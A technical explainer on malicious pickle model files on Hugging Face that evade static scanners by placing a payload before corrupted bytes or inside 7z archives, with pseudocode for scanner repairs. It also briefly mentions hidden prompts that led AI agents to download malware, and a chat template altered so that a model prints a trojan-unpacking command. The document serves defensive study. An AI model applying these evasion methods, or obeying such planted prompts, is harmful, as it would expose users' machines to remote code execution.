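# Corrupted model files that evade malware scanners, and how to detect them

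## How model files run code and how scanners read them

A model file stores what a machine-learning model has learned, mostly as long tables of numbers called weights, along with the description a program needs to rebuild the model. People who train models often give these files away. The largest public site for sharing them is run by the company Hugging Face, and it had 3,273,389 public model repositories in late November 2026, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026).

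Some model formats hold instructions as well as data, and the loader (the program that reads the file and rebuilds the model) carries out those instructions as it reads. The best-known of these formats is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. An attacker can write instructions into a pickle file that run when someone loads it. Python's documentation warns that pickle "is not secure" and that people should load only data they trust.

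Because people load strangers' models anyway, hosting sites and companies scan them for dangerous instructions beforehand. An attacker can evade such a scanner by putting harmful code, the payload, early in the pickle and corrupting the file after it. Loading the file ends in an error, but only after the payload has run. A scanner that expects a valid file may stop at the damage and report nothing. Security researchers found files of this kind on Hugging Face in 2025.

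### The pickle machine

A pickle is a very simple program. Comments in Python's source code describe it as a list of instructions, called opcodes, with no loops or conditionals. The loader executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP.

The loader keeps values on a stack while it builds an object. Each new value goes on top, and later opcodes take values off the top. The value on top when the loader reaches the STOP opcode is the finished object. The loader also has a memo, a numbered store for values that the pickle uses more than once. *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) describes a third area, the metastack, which divides the stack into sections so that a single opcode can handle a group of values.

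Some opcodes stand alone, while others need data, which follows them directly in the file. This data can be a fixed number of bytes, text that runs to the next line break, or a length followed by that many bytes. If the file ends too soon, the program reading it raises an error.

Pickle files are a security risk because their opcodes can do more than build numbers, text and lists. A Python object can belong to any class, including ones pickle's designers didn't know about, so the format lets a pickle name a class or function for the loader to fetch and call. Such a reference is called an import, also known as a "global" in scanners. The GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL opcodes fetch imports, and REDUCE calls them.

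Here is a short pickle that makes a harmless call to print "hello" and then loads as the text "weights". The top of the stack is on the right.

| Opcode and its data | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, "builtins print" | Fetches Python's print function | print |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE, "hello" | Pushes the text | print, "hello" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the top value as a list of one argument | print, ("hello") |
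| REDUCE | Takes off both values, calls print with the argument and pushes the result, which for print is the empty value None | None |
| POP | Throws the top value away | (empty) |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE, "weights" | Pushes the text | "weights" |
| STOP | Ends the program and hands over the top value | (empty) |

The word "hello" appears on the screen at the fourth step, before the loader acts on the three opcodes that follow. The person loading the file still receives "weights" at the end, so they can't tell from the result that anything else happened. In a similar example from Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, an inserted call prints a line, and a friend's message still loads intact just below it.

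A pickle can name functions that already exist on the computer loading it, but it cannot contain new ones. This is a weak limit because Python includes functions such as exec and eval, which run text as code. An attacker can import one of these and supply the code as its argument.

Opcodes other than REDUCE also need watching. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sensitive ones into those that import, those that invoke and those that alter. NEWOBJ, for example, creates an object of an imported class. BUILD restores an object's saved state and can call one of its methods while doing so. SETITEM changes a dictionary entry, which is routine unless Python itself relies on that dictionary.

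### The container around the pickle

Few model files are bare pickles. PyTorch, a very widely used library for building models, saves objects with pickle by default, but since version 1.6.0 it has put the result inside a ZIP archive. This archive is the container. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), it has these entries:

- data.pkl, the pickle of the saved object without its weights;
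- data/, a folder with the weights, one file for each block of numbers;
- byteorder and version, two small entries that the loader needs in order to read the rest correctly.

The pickle describes the model's structure by recording the names of its layers, the shape of each table and a pointer to the table's block in the data folder. Weights can take up many gigabytes, and passing them all through the pickle machine would bring little benefit. Storing them separately also lets PyTorch write a block once when two tables share the same numbers, and lets the loader leave blocks on disk until the model needs them.

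The part of a very large model file that can run code is usually quite small, and a scanner has to find that part first. Damage can be in either of two layers, the container or the pickle. Qin and colleagues note that PyTorch can locate and load a pickle inside a TAR archive, an older format, as well as inside a ZIP archive.

Harmless PyTorch files also import and call Python code. Their pickles typically import OrderedDict, a kind of dictionary, and a PyTorch function that rebuilds tables of numbers, and the REDUCE instruction calls both. A scanner that rejected every pickle containing a call would reject nearly every PyTorch model, so scanners have to determine which calls are acceptable.

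### What a static scanner does

A static scanner reads a model file without loading it. Two widely used ones are Picklescan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face runs on uploads, and ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI. In outline, both work like this:

1. Open the container, if there is one, and find the pickle.
2. List the opcodes in the pickle, together with their data.
3. Collect the imports from that list.
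4. Compare each import with a list of known names, and report the matches.

For the second step, both scanners use pickletools, a module that comes with Python. Its genops function goes through a pickle and returns each opcode with its data and its position in the file. For the pickle above, the first result would be GLOBAL, the text "builtins print" and position zero. The Python documentation recommends pickletools for files from untrusted sources because it does not execute the pickle. When genops reaches REDUCE, it returns the opcode without calling print.

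Static scanning is attractive mainly because the scanner never runs the file. Some tools instead load the file and then study a record of what it did. Qin and colleagues left one of these, ModelTracer, out of their comparison because it has to run a payload to detect it, which is not safe on an ordinary computer.

Picklescan's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, shows an example scan of a demonstration model named "totally-harmless-model". Picklescan 1.0.4 reports an import of eval in the entry archive/data.pkl, then lists one scanned file, one infected file and one dangerous global. It also returns an exit code, which is 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found some, and 2 if the scan failed.

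Step three is harder for some opcodes than for others. GLOBAL carries the name of its import as data, so genops supplies the name directly. STACK_GLOBAL takes the name from the stack, which genops does not rebuild, so the scanner has to work out the name from earlier opcodes. The EXT opcodes carry only a number, which Python looks up in a registry of imports. Qin and colleagues found that a pickle can change this registry before using it, so that the number leads to a dangerous function. In their tests, ModelScan missed every such file, Fickling (a scanner from the security company Trail of Bits) could not scan any of them, and Picklescan flagged them all. Their own scanner, DITTO, simulates the stack and the registry step by step without making the calls.

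The second step has a more basic weakness. Python has no official specification of the pickle format. Applegate and Kellas point out that it instead has three separate programs that read pickles: a loader in Python, a faster one in C, and pickletools. Loading normally uses the C version, so the scanner and the loader read the same bytes with different code. A scan is a good guide to loading only where the two agree.

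### Denylists and allowlists

After collecting the imports, a scanner needs a rule for deciding which ones to accept. It can use a denylist, which rejects the listed imports and accepts all others, or an allowlist, which accepts only the listed imports.

A denylist can catch only the dangerous functions that somebody thought to list, and Python and its add-on packages have an enormous number of functions. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with two models containing hidden code, and both got past two leading scanners. One used functions missing from the scanners' lists, and the other called forbidden functions indirectly. Adding the missing functions to the lists fixes the first problem only until someone finds another unlisted function.

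An allowlist has the reverse problem. A new or unusual function fails the check even if it is harmless, and honest models use plenty of unusual functions. Fickling follows this approach: Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) explains how a developer can enforce a list of safe imports with one line of code. (Restricted loaders apply the same idea during loading itself.)

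Qin and colleagues classify ModelScan as a denylist scanner, Fickling as an allowlist scanner and Picklescan as a hybrid. Picklescan keeps lists of safe and dangerous imports, and marks any import on neither list as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues describe Picklescan as a denylist scanner, which is fair if users act only on the "dangerous" verdict.

The drawbacks of each choice show up in a test by Qin and colleagues on 685 popular pickle files, all benign, for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. Of the files each scanner could read, Fickling flagged 99.4%, Picklescan 22.8% and ModelScan none, though ModelScan could read only 69.5% of the 685. A scanner that flags nearly every file gives its user little information, so it's understandable that hosting sites have preferred something closer to a denylist.

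Both kinds of list are also limited because they classify functions by name, while the harm often depends on the arguments a function receives. For example, some legitimate image-recognition models import getattr, a general-purpose Python function for looking up part of an object. Attackers can use it too, so no fixed list can classify getattr correctly in every file.

### Scanning on Hugging Face in 2026

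Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time the repository changes, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. It now uses several scanners.

Two of these scanners, ClamAV and a pickle import scan, are part of Hugging Face's own system. ClamAV is a free antivirus engine from the networking company Cisco, and the import scan uses Picklescan. At first, ClamAV looked only for conventional malware, not pickle attacks. Cisco has since updated it to detect code-execution risks in common model files such as .pt and .pkl, and now provides scans of every public file on the site.

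Outside companies supply the other scanners on Hugging Face. Guardian, Protect AI's commercial scanner, covers the files of public repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on that company. JFrog, a software-security company, joined in March 2025 and claimed that its scanner removes 96% of the false alarms that other scanners on the site raise. That is the vendor's own figure, but the method is a sensible response to the limits of name lists. The scanner analyses the code it finds in a file to see whether the use is malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. In October 2025 VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, announced that its results would also appear on Hugging Face.

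Each file's page shows the results of these scanners side by side, and the VirusTotal result links to a full public report. For a pickle, the page also lists the imports and highlights the suspicious ones. If any file in a repository counts as unsafe, the whole repository gets a warning. According to Hugging Face, when a file has no badge, its scan may be waiting or still running, or may have ended in an error.

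Clean results from several scanners may not be independent. VirusTotal was adding support for Picklescan and ModelScan when it announced the partnership, and both rely on pickletools, so a flaw in pickletools could affect more than one of the displayed results.

Users also have to interpret the warnings. Kellas and colleagues describe a language model with more than a million downloads whose imports Hugging Face highlighted as suspicious. They established that it was benign only by reading its operations by hand and checking them against the source code of the library that made it, which few visitors will do. Among the popular pickle files that Qin and colleagues collected, 8,859 had a valid Hugging Face result. Of these, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 (about a third) "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers counted all 21 "unsafe" results as false alarms.

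People may well learn to ignore such labels, and many developers do seem to use flagged models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched open-source code for the names of the 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database listed as having security problems in January 2026, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. The usage patterns extracted from the code showed no sign that developers checked where a model came from or cleaned the file before loading it. Some of the flags are probably false alarms, and the database covers other problems besides pickle, so the figure is not a count of dangerous downloads. It does suggest that a warning on a web page has limited effect on what people load.

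### How much pickle is still in use

Pickle is becoming less common among new models, but many pickle files remain. In the most recent count, Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle in 929 (9.3%). Those 929 repositories held 9,544 pickle-based files, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular repository had 7.2 million downloads a month.

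In an earlier count, from March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found a much higher share. Pickle was in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and 21% offered only pickle. Repositories containing pickle were downloaded more than 2.1 billion times a month, and that number had been rising.

The 45% and 9% figures, from a little over a year apart, are not directly comparable. Kellas and colleagues included repositories of every age and identified pickle files by extension. Qin and colleagues included only new repositories and checked whether files without a scan result really used pickle, which ruled out 580 of them. People publishing new models probably now mostly choose other formats, such as safetensors, which holds only weights, while older models stay online and in use. Kellas and colleagues also note that owners who add a safetensors version of a model often leave the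 pickle in place for software that still requires it.

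## Why a file that fails to load can already have run its code

By January 2025 ReversingLabs, a company that sells malware-detection software, had found two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code but had no "unsafe" label. Both were PyTorch models with a damaged pickle. The company named the technique nullifAI because it evaded the AI community's protections. It published its findings on 6 February 2025 in *Malicious ML models discovered on Hugging Face platform*.

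The two models combined a damaged pickle with an unusual archive format. The damage and the format affect scanners and loaders in different ways, though later accounts often treat them as a single trick.

### The two models

ReversingLabs extracted the pickles from their archives and listed the opcodes without running them. In both pickles, the malicious Python code came at the beginning. It was a reverse shell, a program that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and runs the commands it receives. It adapted to the victim's operating system and connected to a fixed IP address. ReversingLabs lists only one address for the two models, so the same person or group probably made both.

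The pickle broke off shortly after the payload, and the researchers' tools could not reconstruct the object it was supposed to build. The researchers wondered what would happen if someone loaded such a file, and whether scanners would detect its dangerous functions.

ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken pickles.

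Most other accounts of the case repeat ReversingLabs' account. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* quotes the ReversingLabs researcher Karlo Zanki and gives the same dates. It calls the payloads "web shells", but that term normally means scripts that an attacker plants on a web server, so ReversingLabs' term is better. *nullifAI*, a short catalogue entry from the open-source software foundation CNCF, confirms the removal and the change to Picklescan. Our knowledge of the two files therefore comes from a single company. The mechanism is easier to verify, because Python's source code is public and anyone can repeat the experiment.

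### What the loader does with a damaged file

Python's loader reads an opcode, runs the function for that opcode, and then reads the next one. In Chromium's copy of the source code, the function for REDUCE makes the call itself, so the call finishes before the loader acts on anything later in the file.

The loader runs a pickle's instructions without first checking that the rest of the pickle is valid, and it can tell that the pickle is complete only when it reaches the STOP instruction. This suits data that may be very large or still arriving over a network, but an error near the end of a file can't prevent code near the beginning from running. Python's *pickle* documentation warns that malicious data can execute code "during unpickling".

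Suppose someone takes the harmless pickle from the previous section, which prints "hello" and loads as the text "weights", and inserts one extra opcode, BINUNICODE, just before STOP. BINUNICODE stores text and should be followed by four bytes that give the text's length, but here those bytes are missing.

| Opcode and its data | What the loader does | What the user has seen |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, "builtins print" | Fetches Python's print function | Nothing |
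| SHORT_BINUNICODE, "hello" | Pushes the text | Nothing |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a list of one argument | Nothing |
| REDUCE | Calls print | "hello" |
| POP | Throws away the empty result | "hello" |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE, "weights" | Pushes the text | "hello" |
| BINUNICODE, data missing | Looks for four bytes, finds one, and raises an error | "hello", then an error message |

The loader finds only one byte, the STOP opcode, and reads it as part of the missing length. It therefore never executes STOP or returns "weights", but "hello" had appeared three opcodes earlier.

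The error does not undo the call. If the pickle had written a file instead of printing a word, the file would still be on the disk. If it had started a separate program, that program could keep running after the loader stopped. A user who blames the error on a bad download and tries to load the same file again will run the payload a second time.

A corrupted model file can run its code only if the payload comes before the damage, because damage at the start of the file would stop the loader before it reached the payload.

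Breaking the file also makes the attack easier to notice. A valid malicious pickle can give the victim a working model along with the hidden code, and the victim may never suspect anything. A broken one gives the victim an error message and no model, so the attacker has little reason to break the file unless the damage gets it past a scanner.

### The one-byte test

ReversingLabs tested this with a pickle whose harmless payload creates a text file and writes a few words into it. The researchers then made a second version by inserting one byte, a BINUNICODE opcode without its data, just before STOP, as in the example above.

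| | Valid pickle | Broken pickle |
|---|---|---|
| Picklescan's result | A security warning | An error, with no dangerous function reported |
| Result of loading | Loaded normally | Ended in an error |
| Payload's text file | Appeared on the disk | Appeared on the disk |

The test is small but well designed. Picklescan warned about the valid pickle, so the function was already on its denylist. Both files had the same payload, so the extra byte, not a gap in the denylist, must be why Picklescan missed the second one.

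In *LLM to RCE using "broken pickles"*, the security-training company SecDim (2025) got the same result with a different kind of file, one for NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. ("RCE" is remote code execution, or running code on someone else's computer.) NumPy does not load pickled objects by default, so the demonstration program had to switch that protection off. The payload was a harmless command that prints the name of the current user.

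SecDim scanned the broken file with Picklescan 0.0.18, which predates the repair. Picklescan printed an error that there was too little data to read a four-byte number, the missing length. Its summary then listed zero scanned files, zero infected files and zero dangerous globals. Loading the file still ran the command, which printed "root", the name of the account with full control of the system. A repaired version of Picklescan flagged the same file.

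People could easily miss an attack like this. In SecDim's demonstration, the scanner's summary showed zero infected files, but also zero scanned files. A person or automated check that read only the infected count would mistake this for a clean result. The program that loaded the model also replaced every loading error with the message "Invalid file", so a user who saw only that message would have little reason to suspect that the file had run any code.

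### Why the scanner lost what it had read

Picklescan used genops to list a pickle's opcodes before it checked the imports. As SecDim explains, an error in a malformed pickle interrupted the scan, so Picklescan never analysed the imports. The loader, according to ReversingLabs, works like an interpreter and acts on opcodes as it reads them. ReversingLabs also says that Picklescan first validates a pickle and scans it only if it is valid. This describes the effect correctly but may suggest a separate validity check, which Picklescan didn't need.

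Before the error occurred, genops had already read the dangerous import, which is in the first opcode in the print example. All the information Picklescan needed to issue a warning came before the corrupted part of the file, but Picklescan discarded it because of an error at the end.

The loader and Picklescan read the bytes the same way, and both correctly reported an error where data was missing. By then, the loader had carried out every earlier instruction, but Picklescan had not yet checked whether any of them were dangerous. To close this gap, a scanner has to keep the imports it finds before an error, which is essentially what Hugging Face's fix made Picklescan do.

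Python could also have closed this gap by checking that a pickle was complete before running it. The broken file in ReversingLabs' test would then have done nothing. But this check would not make pickle safe, since a complete pickle can run the same payload. Nor would it catch every file that fails to load, because some faults appear only during execution. For example, Python's loader raises an error if a pickle refers to a memo entry that doesn't exist, or if STACK_GLOBAL is given a name that isn't text.

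This last kind of fault would not have hidden a payload from genops, which lists opcodes without rebuilding the memo or the stack. Genops would continue past a missing memo entry to the end of the file, giving Picklescan a complete list of opcodes to check. The loader would still fail, and the payload might still run first. The weakness that ReversingLabs found therefore depended on damage that stops the parser, such as missing data or a byte that matches no opcode, rather than on corruption in general.

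### The 7z archive

The archive format, rather than the broken pickle, was probably why Hugging Face failed to flag the two models. They were in 7z archives instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, and ReversingLabs thought this was the likely reason that Picklescan missed them. Picklescan did not yet support 7z, so it presumably never reached the pickles.

The repairs were also separate. The release notes in Safety CLI's *Picklescan* show that version 0.0.20 added support for 7z files. Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities* dates that version to 12 February 2025, six days after ReversingLabs published its post, which already mentioned the repair for broken pickles. Either repair alone would have left the other evasion in place, because a scanner must be able to open a 7z archive to find the pickle inside and must also be able to scan that pickle if it is broken.

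The 7z archive also made the models much less dangerous to ordinary users. PyTorch's default loading function, torch.load, cannot open a 7z archive, so it never reaches the pickle inside. Someone who tried to load one of these models with torch.load would have seen an error, but the reverse shell would not have started. To run the payload, the victim would have had to unpack the archive and load the pickle, or use a program that did both.

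An error from torch.load can come before or after a payload runs. A 7z file causes an error before any opcode has run, but a broken pickle in a normal ZIP container can cause one after the payload has run, if PyTorch's version and settings allow the payload's imports. The broken pickle in a ZIP container would have been more useful to an attacker in January 2025, because it could get past Picklescan and still run when the victim loaded the file normally. ReversingLabs did not report finding any such models.

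It is also unclear whether the attacker broke the pickles on purpose. A ReversingLabs press release (2025) says that attackers "used corrupt Pickle files to evade detection", but the company's technical post is more cautious and gives the 7z format as the likely explanation. If Picklescan couldn't open the archives, the damage to the pickles inside made no difference. The damage may have been a second layer of evasion, in case a scanner did open the archive, or an accident caused by carelessly inserting the payload into an existing pickle. The one-byte test shows that damage alone was enough to defeat Picklescan at the time, but not whether the attacker intended it.

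ReversingLabs' own product, Spectra Assure, did flag the models. Three of its rules matched, for data that can execute code, create new processes and use the network. The company says such behaviour is not always malicious, but that a model's makers should document and approve it. ReversingLabs is reporting its own product's success, and its post gives no false-alarm rate for those rules. Still, the result shows that a static scanner could have found the payload in these files despite the archive format and the damage.

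### A trial rather than a campaign

The two models look like an experiment. The 7z format is the best evidence, since an attacker who wanted many victims would probably not choose a container that PyTorch can't open. The names also suggest this. One repository was called glockr1/ballr7, and the other belonged to a user named who-r-u0000 and had a row of zeros for a title. ReversingLabs notes that the attacker did not imitate a popular model or use a name that people might type by mistake, and says the files look more like a proof of concept for testing a new attack.

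Tomislav Pericin, a co-founder of ReversingLabs, said in the company's press release that the files "appear to be 'proof of concept' rather than active threats". The release also advertises a white paper and a webinar about the attack, so the company has an interest in making its discovery sound serious. That makes its more modest assessment easier to believe.

The attack appears to have been a trial in purpose and scale, but its payload was real. ReversingLabs needed only a text file to demonstrate the flaw, whereas these models contained a reverse shell and an address for it to contact. Anyone who unpacked one and loaded the pickle could have given a stranger control of their computer.

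Actual campaigns tend to put more effort into reaching victims. In November 2026, Düzgün found five malicious models on Hugging Face, with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign hid a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote access, at the end of files in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. The attacker later altered the chat template, which formats each prompt for the model, so that the model would print a command for unpacking the trojan. This gives the attacker a way to get from a download to an infection without using a broken pickle.

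Another example comes from ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons ("skills") for the AI assistant OpenClaw. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) found 341 malicious skills there and attributed 335 to what appeared to be a single campaign. They included 111 supposed cryptocurrency tools and 29 skills with names resembling ClawHub's own. The attackers wrote professional-looking instructions telling users to install an extra program, which was malware. The two nullifAI models had no such disguises or instructions.

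### Later uses of the name

Some 2026 reports use the name nullifAI for much larger attacks. In May, The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) described hundreds of malicious models on Hugging Face alongside the 341 skills on ClawHub. After mentioning more than 100 models that JFrog had found, it called "the attack technique" nullifAI, but cited no evidence that those models used 7z archives or broken pickles.

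Tech Jack Solutions' *Two Pickle Attacks on Hugging Face in 10 Days* (2026) presented nullifAI as a coordinated attack on Hugging Face and ClawHub, "identified" on 8 May 2026, and urged readers to check which models they had downloaded around that date. But 8 May is only the day The Next Web published its article. Tech Jack Solutions also acknowledged that it could not identify the researchers who made the discovery.

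The original research does not support the connection. Koi, which found the 341 skills, describes fake installation instructions and mentions neither pickle nor nullifAI. SecurityWeek reports separate research by the security company Acronis, which found attackers on ClawHub using hidden prompts to make AI agents download malware, and attackers on Hugging Face hosting files in repositories for multi-step infections. These attacks use the same sites but work differently. A scanner that handled broken pickles perfectly would not stop a user from following a fake installation guide.

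The mistake also affects the advice people receive. Tech Jack Solutions warned in May 2026 that 7z compression would get a malicious model past Picklescan, but Picklescan had supported 7z since February 2025.

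## Scanning everything before the error

Hugging Face fixed Picklescan so that it keeps the opcodes it reads before an error and checks their imports. The fix works for any file that stops the scanner and the loader at the same place, but the scanner can still miss a payload if it stops earlier than the loader.

### The old and new procedures

The repair is possible because genops returns each opcode before it reads the next, as gopy's notes on Python's source code describe. If a scanner instead requests the complete list in one step, an error leaves it with no list, so it loses even the opcodes that came before the error.

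In pseudocode, the old procedure looks like this:

```
opcodes = the full list from genops      (an error here ends the scan)
imports = the imports named in opcodes
report the dangerous imports
```

The repaired procedure stores each opcode as it arrives:

```
imports = empty list
error = none

while the file has unread bytes:
    opcodes = empty list
    try:
        for each opcode from genops:
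            add it to opcodes
    if genops raises an error:
        error = the error message
    add the imports named in opcodes to imports

report the dangerous imports, and the error if there is one
```

The outer loop also helps with undamaged files, which can hold several pickles one after another. genops stops at the end of each pickle, so the scanner has to call it again for the next. After an error, the loop restarts the scan from the next unread byte. Each attempt reads at least one byte, so the loop always ends, but it can be slow on a large file that is mostly not pickle because it may restart many times.

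A scanner could also check each import as soon as it is read, without waiting for genops to finish. It would then have findings to report even if a time limit or something else stopped the whole scan.

### Both procedures on one broken pickle

This harmless pickle has ten opcodes. It creates an empty OrderedDict, as many real PyTorch files do, then prints "hello" and breaks. Each opcode's position is the number of bytes before it.

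| Position | Opcode and its data | What the loader does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | PROTO, 4 | Notes the version of the pickle format |
| 2 | GLOBAL, "collections OrderedDict" | Fetches OrderedDict |
| 27 | EMPTY_TUPLE | Pushes an empty list of arguments |
| 28 | REDUCE | Creates an empty OrderedDict |
| 29 | GLOBAL, "builtins print" | Fetches print |
| 45 | SHORT_BINUNICODE, "hello" | Pushes the text |
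| 52 | TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a list of one argument |
| 53 | REDUCE | Calls print, and "hello" appears |
| 54 | POP | Throws away the empty result |
| 55 | BINUNICODE, data missing | Looks for four bytes, finds one, and raises an error |

Suppose the scanner's denylist includes print, a harmless stand-in for a function such as exec, and the scanner accepts OrderedDict as safe. Genops returns nine opcodes and then raises an error at position 55, whichever procedure the scanner uses.

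| | Old procedure | Repaired procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Opcodes kept | None | 9 |
| Imports checked | None | OrderedDict and print |
| Report | An error | An error and one dangerous import, print |

The repaired scanner then tries to read more bytes, but none are left because `genops` reached the end of the file when it tried to read the missing data. In this example, the scanner finds `print` only because it kept the earlier opcodes.

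### SecDim's before-and-after test

SecDim scanned its broken NumPy file with both an unrepaired and a repaired version of Picklescan.

| | Version 0.0.18 | Latest version in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | Too little data to read a four-byte number | The same error |
| Dangerous import named | None | system, from the posix module |
| Scanned files | 0 | 1 |
| Infected files | 0 | 1 |
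| Dangerous globals | 0 | 1 |

The repair did not make the file readable, and both versions printed the same error. The newer version also named the function that would run the command and counted the file as scanned and infected.

SecDim explains that the error stopped the old version from analysing "the subsequent data", and that the new version saves the error and continues with the next byte. This explanation of the test is slightly misleading, because the dangerous import came before the damage. As in the ten-opcode example, there was nothing left to scan after the error.

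The test covers one file with one kind of damage, at the very end of the file. It is good evidence that the fixed Picklescan detects the trick ReversingLabs demonstrated. It doesn't show how Picklescan handles damage in the middle of a file, or a file that causes an error in the scanner but not when it is loaded.

### Which version contains the repair

The fix almost certainly arrived in Picklescan 0.0.19. SecDim's test alone can't establish this, because it compared 0.0.18 with a version several releases later. SecDim did not give the newer version's number, but it was probably 0.0.24, the latest release when SecDim published its post on 29 March 2025. According to the package index piwheels, 0.0.24 came out on 9 March and the next release on 6 April.

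The release notes narrow the choice. Safety CLI reproduces them for versions 0.0.20 to 0.0.24:

| Version | Release date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.20 | 12 February 2025 | Support for 7z archives |
| 0.0.21 | 26 February 2025 | Functions of the package installer pip added to the denylist |
| 0.0.22 | 6 March 2025 | Pickles with unusual file extensions, and more dangerous functions |
| 0.0.23 | 9 March 2025 | Two faults in reading ZIP archives |
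| 0.0.24 | 9 March 2025 | Password-protected ZIP archives |

None of these notes mentions broken pickles. Since 0.0.18 lacked the repair, that leaves 0.0.19, which came out on 29 January 2025.

The dates also fit. ReversingLabs reported the malicious models on 20 January, nine days before that release, and wrote on 6 February that Hugging Face had already changed Picklescan. Version 0.0.19 was the only release between those dates. This is still an inference, because release notes can leave things out.

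Anyone still using 0.0.18 or earlier should update, though not to 0.0.19, which can't open 7z archives and lacks the many later repairs.

### When the repair is enough

Two positions in the file determine whether a partial scan has covered everything that ran:

- L is where the loader stops, either because of an error or because it has reached STOP.
- S is where the scanner stops, meaning the end of the unbroken stretch, starting from the beginning of the pickle, in which it has checked every import.

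If S is at or after L, and the scanner and the loader read the bytes in the same way, the scanner has checked every import the loader fetched. This is because the loader executes a pickle's opcodes in file order, so it can't have fetched an import after L, and the scanner has checked everything before S.

S has to measure how far the scanner has checked, not just how far it has read. Version 0.0.18 would read the ten-opcode pickle as far as position 55 but check no imports, so its S is 0.

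| Scan of the ten-opcode pickle | L | S | Is S at or after L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan 0.0.18 | 55 | 0 | No |
| Repaired procedure | 55 | 55 | Yes |
| Repaired procedure, but the scanner stops early | 55 | 29 | No |

The middle row meets the condition. The loader fetched OrderedDict at position 2 and print at position 29 before it failed. The scanner checked both, so it could warn about print without reaching a valid end to the pickle.

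S can also come after L, for example when a missing memo entry stops the loader but not genops. The scanner may then warn about an import that this loader would never reach. That mistake does little harm when the file comes from an untrusted source, particularly since another loader may reach the import.

In the last row of the table, the scanner stops at position 29, just before the import of print. It may have reached a size limit, failed because of its own bug, or rejected something that the loader accepts. It has checked only OrderedDict, which is harmless, but the loader continues to position 55 and prints "hello" on the way. Keeping the earlier opcodes doesn't help, because the dangerous import isn't among them.

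For six months after the repair, Picklescan still had a bug that could cause this kind of failure. According to VulnCheck, versions before 0.0.27 could raise an unexpected exception while working out which import a STACK_GLOBAL opcode referred to, and an attacker could use this to get a malicious file past the scanner. The exception came from Picklescan's own analysis of the opcodes, not from genops. The repaired pseudocode has the same weakness, since it catches errors while reading opcodes but not while looking for imports in them. A scanner needs to catch both kinds of error and keep what it has already found.

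A scanner can report S, but it usually can't determine L, because finding L for certain would mean loading the file. L also depends on the user's loader. If the scanner reaches the end of the file without an error, S can't be before L for any loader. If it stops at an error, S is before L unless the loader stops at the same point or earlier. In SecDim's test, the payload and the error were both visible, but someone who has only a scan report must assume that the loader might get further.

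It helps if the scanner at least reports how far it got. According to its documentation, *modelaudit-picklescan*, a pickle scanner on PyPI from the makers of the open-source scanner ModelAudit, reports both the number of bytes scanned and the total. When it reaches its default limit of one million opcodes, it marks the scan as partial but keeps looking for dangerous imports in up to 100 MiB of further data.

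### Reading on after the error

If the scanner stops before the loader does, the repaired procedure may still find the payload, because it resumes at the next unread byte. In the example where the scanner stops at position 29, the procedure would find `print` if it could resume at exactly that position.

After an error, a scanner has to guess where to resume. Pickle doesn't mark where each opcode begins, so the scanner can be sure of an opcode's position only if it has correctly read everything before it. Many opcodes are ordinary letters, so a scanner that resumes in the middle of some text can misread that text as instructions.

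If the scanner resumes one byte too late, at position 30, it misses the byte for GLOBAL and starts reading opcodes at the text "builtins", which is followed by "print". The letter b is the code for BUILD, u for SETITEMS, and i for INST, an old opcode that also names an import. INST takes its module and function names from the rest of the text, so the scanner reports an import of print from a module called "ltins". No denylist includes that module, so a scanner that relies only on a denylist would miss the import, though one that treats unknown imports as suspicious would still flag it.

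STACK_GLOBAL causes another problem because it relies on earlier opcodes for the import's name. If the name came before the error and the scanner starts a new list of opcodes afterward, the new list won't contain the name. The scanner could keep the old list, but it can't reliably determine what the loader's stack would contain after the part it failed to read.

Anything found after an error is therefore a useful warning, but finding nothing there is weak evidence of safety. This is also why S ends at the first error, even if the scanner later reaches the end of the file. The scanner may have skipped part of the file, and the payload could be there.

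Still, trying to continue scanning after an error is better than stopping. In March 2026, the automated code reviewer CodeRabbit examined mldangelo's *fix: expand dangerous pickle primitive coverage* (2026), a proposed change to ModelAudit. ModelAudit already had a parser that could resume after an error, but one of its checks for dangerous imports used plain genops. CodeRabbit pointed out that an error in a later pickle would cut that check's list short, and recommended using the recovering parser there too.

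### Recognising the import

Even when S is at or after L, the scanner must still recognise the dangerous imports it finds. The repair gives Picklescan more imports to check but adds nothing to the lists it checks them against.

According to Picklescan's developer guide, its lists of safe and dangerous functions need updating when a bug report or security advisory reveals a missed function. The developer creates a sample pickle that calls the function, writes a test and confirms that it fails. The developer then adds the function to the list, confirms that the test passes, and keeps the test to prevent the gap from reopening.

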